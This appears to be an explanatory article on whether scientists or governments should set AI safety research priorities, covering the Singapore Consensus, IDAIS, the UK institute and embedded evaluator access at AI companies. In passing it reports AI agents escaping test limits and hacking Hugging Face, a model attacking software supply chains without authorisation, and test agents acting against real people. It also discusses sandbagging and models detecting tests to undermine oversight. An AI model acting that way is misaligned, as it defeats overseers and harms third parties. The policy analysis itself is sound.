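# Should scientists or governments set the priorities for AI safety research?

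## What it means to set research priorities, and who controls the money and the access

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of control, which occurs when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Much of it concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so. Since 2023, groups of scientists, government institutes and international organisations have published views on which problems in this field deserve attention. That raises the question of whether scientists, governments or both together should set the priorities.

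Money, computing power and skilled people are scarce, so whoever sets research priorities also decides which risks go unstudied. A team that spends two years learning to detect deception in AI models can't use that time to study whether those models could help someone build a biological weapon.

### Agendas, money and access

An organisation can steer research by publishing an agenda, by paying for work, or by granting access to models and data. A research agenda states which problems researchers should work on, but those who disagree can ignore it if no money is attached. Funding has more influence because few projects can continue without money for salaries and computing. Access matters because many of the open questions concern systems that only a few companies have. Even a fully funded researcher may need a company's permission to see the model, its training records or the logs of its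 use.

An evidence assessment reviews what researchers know and do not know but, unlike an agenda, makes no recommendations. It still shapes priorities, because a gap identified in a respected review becomes an argument for funding work to fill it.

The main bodies that publish agendas or assessments, or that direct research themselves, are these:

- The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda that AI scientists drew up after a conference in Singapore in 2025.
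- The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists, many of them from China and the West, who issue joint statements.
- The International AI Safety Report (the International Report) is an evidence assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and that the UK government commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit.
- The UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute), which went by the name AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced AI and researches its risks for the British government.
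- The US centre, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute, then became CAISI and, in autumn 2026, CAISSI.
- China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of Chinese research institutions.
- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) consists of 40 experts, and the UN General Assembly established it in August 2025.
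- The European Union's expert bodies include a scientific panel that advises the European Commission on general-purpose AI.

### Four tests

Scholars of science advice have long asked why decision makers use some research and ignore the rest. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that information needs to be credible, salient and legitimate. It is credible if its users regard it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient if it bears on a choice someone has to make and arrives in time. It is legitimate if the people concerned believe that the process was fair and took account of their values and interests. According to *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003),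 the journal article on the same framework, efforts to connect science to action work better when they raise all three at once.

Each attribute has a threshold, and high scores on two do not make up for failure on the third. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which was intended for the parties to the UN biodiversity convention. Those parties had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored its findings. The founders of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put credibility first, with peer review and careful vetting, but participants from developing countries soon began to ask why so few of their own scientists were taking part. Researchers have since applied the framework well outside environmental policy, for instance in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*.

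For bodies that set AI safety priorities, the framework can be turned into four tests:

| Test | Question | Root in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do the people whom the choice affects have reason to think the process fair, including the choice of who took part? | Legitimacy |
| Expertise | Do those choosing the problems understand the science well enough to judge what is important and tractable? | Credibility |
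| Independence | Can a company, government or funder bend the choice to suit its own interests? | Credibility and legitimacy |
| Policy relevance | Would the results help someone with a decision to make, in time to make it? | Salience |

Cash and colleagues treat independence partly under credibility rather than as a fourth criterion, because people who cannot judge the science themselves look at the process and discount results they think "interests" produced. AI safety research needs a separate test for independence because companies build the systems under study, decide who may look inside them and pay for some of the research.

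The tests can conflict. Suppose a ministry that must soon decide whether to license AI developers helps to draft a research agenda. The agenda will probably contain the questions the ministry needs answered, which makes it relevant to policy. It may also leave out questions whose answers would embarrass the ministry, and readers may suspect this even if it doesn't. Excluding officials protects independence but may produce an agenda that nobody in government can use. Separating the choice of scope from the analysis is a partial solution. In the US National Assessment of Climate Change, the organisers brought in regional stakeholders to decide the scope and left the later analysis to experts.

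### Philanthropies and companies as funders

Philanthropies and AI companies also influence priorities because they pay for a good deal of safety research, and neither has to win an election or pass peer review before backing a project. A foundation with a strong view about which risks matter can create a subfield in a few years by funding it.

Estimates of funding are patchy. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that Open Philanthropy, the foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave around $12 million in 2024 to technical work on oversight and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Transformer, a news outlet funded mainly by the same foundation, called it the largest philanthropic funder in the area. Also in 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced £59 million (about $79 million) for one programme, Safeguarded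 AI. Funding has since grown quickly in places. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly six times Open Philanthropy's 2024 figure.

These numbers cannot be added into a meaningful total, because the first is a year's grants in one category, the second a programme budget, and the third a set of pledges to one organisation. They also leave out what the companies spend on their own safety teams, so they are not enough to determine which kind of funder is largest. They do show that one or two large decisions can change the balance between funders.

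### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK institute leads, combines all these sources of money. It started in 2025 with £15 million. On the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, the project listed its first backers, including the British and Canadian institutes, ARIA, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government department and several others joined later. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients could also get computing resources, credits for commercial models, advice from the institute's researchers and introductions to venture capital investors.

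The UK AI Security Institute's own staff wrote its list of research topics, *Our priority research areas*. The list has two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them. The staff said they had deliberately favoured areas they thought the field underrates. They also said they had described some topics in much more detail than others, mostly because the institute's teams or their collaborators had worked on them. One of these topics was debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can find the errors. The staff warned applicants not to read the extra detail as a sign of importance, and welcomed proposals on unlisted problems. They also pointed applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research for ideas.

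The UK AI Security Institute said a group of expert advisers would "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. The advisers include Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, the Redwood Research chief executive Buck Shlegeris and the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, who, as Transformer noted, also sits on OpenAI's board. The institute's overview of the project omits how the fund chose among applications and what share each backer paid, so an outsider cannot judge whether backers had any say over particular grants.

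Mixed funding has advantages. The fund nearly doubled as backers joined, and it could let academics run experiments that a university budget would rarely cover. A government body wrote the topics, so companies could support alignment research without choosing the questions. The call also invited researchers in fields such as cognitive science and information theory, who might never have applied to an AI company or a foundation that specialises in AI risk.

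Critics of such arrangements have reason to worry about independence. Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for research into the dangers of systems like their own, and grantees who need a company's models have an incentive to stay on good terms with it. Staff also move between the funders. ARIA and Anthropic both back the Alignment Project, and in September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while keeping his ARIA post. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked the government what safeguards it had.

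None of this proves that a company has influenced a grant. It seems likelier that the fund's goals favour research the companies want, without any interference from them. Both goals concern the behaviour of AI systems, a problem the companies also want solved. The UK government said at the launch that "solving alignment removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". A better method for monitoring AI agents fits the goals well, but a study of whether companies use the monitors they already have fits them less well. A researcher planning that study would have to find the money elsewhere and then ask the companies for the records.

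### Who gets to look inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, argued that this prevents evaluators from assessing serious risks. A model may do damage inside the company long before release, and many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, well before there was a finished model to examine.

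Even pre-release testing can depend on a company's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute in September 2026. In December a minister told MPs in a written answer, *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), that the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the most capable models before deployment. The two statements are compatible, but the September refusal shows that a government may not get access to a model it wants to test.

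Anthropic went further with the nonprofit METR, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact some sensitive material.

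Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much that power matters. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on the missing material. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, on the grounds that it could help rival developers.

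Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked for the full text of METR's report, and Anthropic refused. Writing for the company, White (2026) conceded in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, 4 December, under the same title. He accepted the case against publishing the report but not the case against showing it to a committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December.

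OpenAI's terms are more restrictive, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and stated that they were not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce has six weeks for its assessment. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce embeds, decides on any request for further access, sees the report in advance and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. It takes no payment, can tell readers if the restrictions affected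 its conclusions, and will give the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also gain time before publication. Its September principles for assessors included a chance to fix problems first, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), and its November protocols provide for disclosure periods.

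In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had narrow scopes and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She said only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

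For research priorities, the scope of these agreements matters as much as the redactions. METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. METR sets its own priorities, but only within the run that OpenAI has agreed to open to it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pay them from industry fees and assign them to audits, so that developers could not pick their own. The fees would be opt-in, however, so the clearinghouse's income would still depend on companies' willingness to join.

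## The case for scientists setting the priorities

Those who want scientists to set the priorities argue that only researchers can tell which problems two years of work would solve. They add that scientists from rival states agreed about AI risks before their governments did, and that researchers tend to keep working on a problem after an election changes a ministry's priorities.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the consensus's second edition, judged the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse imagery comparatively mature. The main obstacles are a lack of common standards, slow adoption and safeguards that users can strip out. By contrast, researchers still need reliable ways to make open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, "unlearn" dangerous skills. A minister would see that both harms are serious,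 but it takes a specialist to see that the first mainly needs standards while the second still needs basic research.

Supporters also argue that scientists are more independent. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels wrote that commercial money and national security worries had put AI in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious". He argued that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside could correct this. "Disinterested" is too strong, because the signatories at the 2024 Venice meeting he was praising included the chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and a researcher at Anthropic. Gardels also co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting.

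### The Asilomar precedent

Advocates often cite the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the dangers. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated risk, and not to do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its 1976 guidelines on their recommendations and later relaxed them when the feared accidents did not happen. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, chose the same venue for a 2017 conference on AI.

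Critics object that the scientists defined the risk narrowly. The organisers confined the discussion mainly to whether altered organisms might escape and make people ill, and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans. The participants were also judging their own field, and many wanted to get on with the experiments. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. Defenders reply that the participants could not have reached any agreement in under four days with a wider agenda.

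Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can spot a hazard before governments do and restrain themselves for a while. It is weaker evidence that they should set a research agenda, because the participants were deciding how to do experiments safely, not which dangers most needed study. The NIH could also enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, but no public body has that leverage over the leading AI companies. Berg himself warned in *Nature* in 2008 that it would be too late for this kind of exercise once corporate scientists dominated a field.

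### How the Singapore Consensus came about

Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries on 26 April 2025. A committee of eight academics, among them Bengio, Tegmark and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, had already prepared a consultation draft. According to *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), the draft combined the International Report with more than a dozen existing frameworks. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text over several rounds to bring out the points of broad agreement.

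The final text divided technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and severe a harm is, including tests for dangerous capabilities and secure facilities for outside auditors. Development covers specifying how a system should behave, building it to that specification and verifying the result. Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves.

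Participants from 13 countries met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the second edition followed in July. The steering committee now had 14 members. Casper and Mindermann made societal resilience, meaning society's ability to prepare for and respond to failures and misuse, a fourth area. It had been a subsection under control in 2025, and they promoted it because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. They also called three priorities critical:

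- preventing and recovering from misuse, particularly cyberattacks, sexual abuse imagery and biological threats;
- making open-weight models safer, since these trail the best closed models by an estimated 3 to 12 months;
- finding methods of evaluation, alignment and control that still work on models that undermine oversight, for instance by recognising when they are under test.

### A list more than a ranking

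The 2025 edition did not rank problems. Tegmark and colleagues said they had tried to be "inclusive" of topics suggested by researchers in academia, industry and civil society, and rounds of comment tend to add more topics than they remove. The 2026 edition goes further by naming critical priorities, but these are broad enough to cover cyber defence, biosecurity, abuse imagery, open models, evaluation, alignment and control. A separate note for policymakers covers seven policy areas and lists several urgent research directions under each. A funder who can afford only one proposal in ten could use the document to justify almost any technical safety project, but would find it less help in deciding which to reject.

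Both editions have a principle for finding problems on which rivals can cooperate. Tegmark and colleagues call these "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would gain from sharing widely, even with competitors. They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on aviation safety information and standards, because an accident reduces confidence in flying as a whole. In AI, the candidates include methods for evaluating risk, ways to verify that a developer has kept a commitment, and thresholds at which a risk requires action.

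The comparison is useful, but it leaves out regulators. Aircraft makers need official certification for their designs, and an international convention requires states to investigate accidents. AI developers have much lighter duties. Safety information can also be commercially valuable, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. Casper and Mindermann partly acknowledge this by limiting the idea to research outside "areas of sensitive intellectual property". An agenda that favours what competitors will share may therefore neglect problems that researchers can study only with a company's confidential information.

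Leaving out policy research is a bigger drawback. Both editions cover only technical work, so they exclude studies of liability, licensing, whistleblower protection and whether companies follow their own safety policies. Yet Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If they are right, some of the most valuable research would be on why developers do not use the methods they already have. The limit has a reasonable defence, since computer scientists have no special authority on liability law and delegates from 13 countries would have found it harder to agree on. The organisers at Asilomar accepted a similar limit for much the same reasons.

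### How far scientists lead the process

The 2025 committee consisted entirely of academics, but two of the five writing coordinators came from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. In 2026 IMDA staff held one of the 14 seats on the steering committee, two of the seven writing coordinator posts and four of the seven places in the secretariat. Another committee member came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body representing leading AI developers. The three lead writers were researchers from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Contributors in both years spoke for themselves, not their employers.

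The sources for the 2025 draft included agendas or frameworks from the UK institute, the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The scientists chose what to keep, but governments and companies had already written much of the material they chose from, so the scientists' role was closer to editing than leading. The list may still be right, because a topic that academics, officials and company researchers all independently consider important probably is important. But because the draft drew on government documents, agreement between the Singapore list and a government's own list is weak evidence for either.

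Casper and Mindermann hope that the consensus will "inform research funding". No funder appears to have announced a programme that follows it. The UK institute's staff pointed applicants for the Alignment Project to other lists, but not to this one. Any influence would be hard to trace, because staff from two of that project's backers, ARIA and Schmidt Sciences, took part in the 2025 meeting. If one of them now funds a topic on the list, it may be following the consensus, or it may have helped to put that topic on the list.

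### Agreement between Chinese and Western scientists

IDAIS offers the best evidence that scientists can agree across rival states. Bengio, Russell and two scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first meeting in 2023. The Safe AI Forum now runs the series. It started as a project of the research nonprofit FAR.AI and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). There have been five meetings, each ending in a joint statement:

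- **Oxford, October 2023.** The signatories wanted governments to register powerful models and require independent audits. As CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) records, they also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They asked governments to fund academic and nonprofit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.
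- **Beijing, March 2024.** In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its designers about any of these. They repeated the call for a third of research budgets.
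- **Venice, September 2024.** The scientists proposed global funds for independent research on safety and verification, with money from states, philanthropists and companies. Gardels reports that the funds were eventually to reach a third of AI research and development.
- **Shanghai, July 2025.** Concordia AI's *Special Edition* lists three requests: safety assurance from developers, red lines that others can verify, and investment in research on systems that are safe by design.
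- **London, April 2026.** The signatories turned to cyberattacks and biological misuse by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. They asked governments to "fund sustained safety research" on safeguards but named no share of any budget, according to the English text in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

The one-third target is memorable but hard to apply. Neither the Oxford nor the Beijing statement explains why a third is the right share or what counts as safety spending, and a company could meet the target by relabelling product reliability work as safety. The London statement is less ambitious about funding but more useful for choosing projects. For example, it recommends research on filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of training data and tests of whether the filters work at the scale of commercial models.

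Philanthropies pay for at least part of the dialogues. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for them. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* records two further grants to the forum from Open Philanthropy, totaling $1,167,513. Scientists who meet with foundation funding are independent of ministries, but they need a foundation that shares their interest in extreme risks.

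The scientists could sign terms their governments had not agreed to, because each signature bound only the person who signed. A day after the Oxford statement was released, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm but included no red lines, compulsory registration or spending target. A government that accepts such terms has to carry them out and will worry that its rival won't.

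It also helped that the statements focus on dangers that would benefit neither country, such as a system that escapes human control or a terrorist with a new pathogen. The philosopher Toby Ord, who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" on safety, Silicon UK reported.

The independence of the Chinese signatories is harder to judge. Those in Shanghai included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and two staff members of a research academy under China's industry ministry. Senior Chinese officials met the scientists after the Beijing dialogue and "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Hi-Network's *western and chinese researchers identify red lines to prevent ai existential risks* described the officials' attendance as a sign of tacit government support. The Chinese scientists probably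 went further than official policy, but only as far as the state would tolerate. That may be a diplomatic strength, since a statement that Beijing disliked would have had little effect in China.

Governments later moved in the same direction. Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference contained his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, almost three years after the Oxford signatories had warned of them. *Forum* adds that it is unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as safety researchers do. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments began a dialogue on AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*). The scientists may have made these talks easier to start, but more capable models and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave both governments reasons of their own to talk.

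### The International Report

Scientists control the text of the International Report, while governments control much of the support for it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) records that the countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to support it. The secretariat for the second edition, published in February 2026, consisted of nine people from the UK institute and five from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

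Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) set out rules that protect the writers from their sponsors. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave "technical feedback only". Specialists reviewed the early drafts. The panel then commented on a combined draft, along with senior academics and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers had full discretion over the content and adopted the comments they thought appropriate. Governments therefore could not vote on the wording, whereas they can at the IPCC, the climate panel. In return, the writers make no specific policy recommendations.

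The 29 countries include China but not the United States, which had a representative on the panel for the 2025 edition. The American government's absence did little harm to the report's expertise, because researchers at Stanford, Harvard and MIT helped to write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied reviewers. The absence matters more for the report's policy relevance, because most of the leading developers are American and the US government has the most power over them.

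The report's history also partly supports the claim that scientific bodies outlast governments. A Conservative government commissioned the report, and a Labour minister wrote a foreword to the second edition, while Bengio remained chair throughout. But the report still depended on the new government for staff. Ministers could stop it by reassigning nine officials, even though they cannot change its text.

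The report prescribes no research, but its account of what researchers do not know has influenced a research agenda. The Singapore committee started from the 2025 edition and linked its own chapter on risk assessment to the matching part of the report. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Five months later Casper and Mindermann included tests that stay reliable even when models can detect them among their critical priorities. Other researchers had also noticed the problem, so the report was probably not the only cause, but it gave the Singapore writers a source that 29 governments had helped to review.

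A gap can get this kind of attention only if it falls within the report's scope. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. For 2026, Bengio's team consulted widely, then narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel's work. Researchers who study bias or energy use can no longer cite the latest edition to show a funder that their questions remain open.

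## The case for governments setting the priorities

The first argument for governments is that they are accountable to the public. Voters can remove a government that overlooks a danger, but they cannot remove the members of the Singapore committee, whom nobody elected. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November 2026 that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Few people choose a party for its research agenda, so in practice much of the job of holding governments to account falls to parliaments. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), for example, listed ten gaps in Britain's controls on AI.

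Governments also know things that academics don't. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute argued that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. A university team testing whether a model helps someone write malicious code can't read the intelligence on who is planning an attack.

Governments can also fund research on a large scale. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the UK institute, more than four times what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. Governments can also turn a finding into a legal duty, while a scientist who shows that a safeguard fails can only publish the result and hope that developers respond.

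### How the UK institute chooses topics

The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the AI Security Institute. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, its staff explained that they favour:

- risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security;
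- risks that the most advanced AI makes particularly worse;
- solutions that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver.

The agenda does not weight these criteria. The last one has the most influence on which problems the institute takes on and which it leaves to others, because a serious problem can fail it if universities or companies could solve it just as well.

The staff used the criteria to select six risk domains. Cyber misuse covers AI-assisted hacking. Dual-use science covers systems whose scientific skill could also help someone do harm, for instance with biological or chemical agents. Criminal misuse covers other crimes, such as fraud. Autonomous systems covers AI that escapes control or acts harmfully without meaningful oversight. Societal resilience, new in 2025, covers the effects of widespread use on the economy and essential services. Human influence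 covers manipulation, deception and emotional dependence.

Within a domain, the work usually starts with a threat and ends with a measurement. For cyber misuse, staff and the National Cyber Security Centre identify attacks that could do serious damage, define the skills a model would need to carry them out, and write tests for those skills. They had built more than 80 automated tests by the time of the agenda. Specialists also probe models by hand, because automated tests often miss what a skilled attacker could extract. For autonomous systems, staff use fault tree analysis, a method from the nuclear and aviation industries that works backwards from a disaster to the failures that could cause it. One result was a set of 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet.

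The institute tries to have an impact in three ways. It briefs decision makers, mainly in the British and American governments and among national security partners. It turns findings into standards and protocols that it hopes developers and other countries will adopt. It also tests companies' models and tells the companies what problems it finds.

Working with security agencies means keeping some work secret. The institute's staff omitted the details of their dual-use science work and said they could not publish the full scope of their methods and objectives. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the institute has chosen the right biological risks to study, or whether an academic team is about to repeat its work. The institute does publish some research, including an October 2026 study of whether filtering training data makes open-weight protein models safer. The filtering worked, but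 further training could undo it.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, is the AI Security Institute's closest successor to its 2025 research agenda. The institute's list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, runs to late October 2026 and includes no later document titled "Research Agenda". The new document sets out the technical practices that staff think developers most urgently need, and warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a system. The 2025 agenda already included research on loss of control inside AI companies, but the newer document focuses on the development process.

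### Influence without legal powers

The institute's findings reach the top of government, where they have drawn a response that few academic reports get. In late November 2026 the institute wrote to Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though it called this highly uncertain. It added that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. Burnham had the letter published, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

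The government also influences the institute. Burnham's office announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. This makes the institute's work more relevant to policy, but it also means a prime minister can decide what its researchers do next to suit a diplomatic timetable.

The argument about legal duties is weaker in Britain. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) praised the institute for finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but pointed out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. The MPs' committee listed the same gap, and Anthropic's refusal in September illustrated it. In October the institute said it had no wish to "mandate requirements". Parliament could give the institute stronger powers, but for now its agenda depends on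 companies' consent, much as an academic's does.

Companies also contribute to government research. The October package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits could be worth twice the public money, although they cost the companies less than cash would. If a lab plans its experiments around two firms' products, it will find those products harder to drop.

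There is some evidence that the UK institute can resist this kind of pressure. Although OpenAI helps to fund the Alignment Project, the institute reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The institute also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

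### The UK and Singapore lists compared

If scientists and governments wanted very different research, the difference should show in their lists. The table sets the seven policy areas of the 2026 Singapore Consensus beside the institute's six domains:

| UK institute, May 2025 | Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Cyber misuse risk | Close |
| Dual-use science | Biological and chemical security | Close in subject, but the UK details are secret |
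| Autonomous systems | Loss of control and oversight of automated AI development | Close |
| Human influence | Mental health and consumer protection | Partial |
| Societal resilience | AI agents in the economy | Partial |
| Criminal misuse | No general area; child safety and image-based abuse has its own | Partial |
| No separate domain; a topic under safeguards | Open-weight model safety and security | Different prominence |

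The two lists also match closely on the research itself. On cyber misuse, both include harder tests and ways to give defenders an advantage. On loss of control, both prioritize "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test, hiding what it can do.

The partial matches reflect different starting points. The institute studies crime with the Home Office and the police and looks for harm to UK citizens, so it covers fraud and embezzlement, while a group from 13 countries has no police force to consult. On mental health, Casper and Mindermann want trials of psychological effects with a gradual rollout, as for a new medicine, and research to stop models reinforcing users' harmful beliefs. The institute's agenda touched on this with plans to study people's emotional bonds with chatbots and whether chatbots' advice improves wellbeing. It also covered threats to economic stability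 from changes in the labour market, which none of the Singapore areas does. Ministers have a reason to care about jobs, and the October package included £10 million a year to study how AI will affect employment.

Some of the apparent disagreement between the two documents comes from the fourteen months between them. The agenda mentioned child sexual abuse material only as an emerging area, but the institute published its approach to the problem in December 2025. It had also published work on managing open-weight models by August 2025 and on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, by April 2026. By the time the second Singapore list came out, the institute was working on much of what its agenda had covered only briefly.

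The two camps therefore disagree less about which AI risks are serious than the debate over who should set priorities might suggest. They did not reach this agreement independently, though, since the Singapore writers drew on the institute's material in 2025 and one of the institute's staff contributed to the 2026 edition. Neither list has a separate heading for discrimination by AI systems, so a researcher who studies biased hiring software would get little help from either.

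### The US centre under two presidents

The American institute began under President Biden, inside the standards agency NIST, and at first worked much like the British one. The two signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models together and share research. By the end of that year they had jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release.

The US AI Safety Institute's priorities changed soon after Donald Trump returned to office. Will Knight reported in *Wired* in March 2025 that NIST had sent new instructions to the institute's partner scientists. NIST dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", along with work on labelling AI-generated content, and asked researchers to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus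 on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess rival countries' AI systems, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

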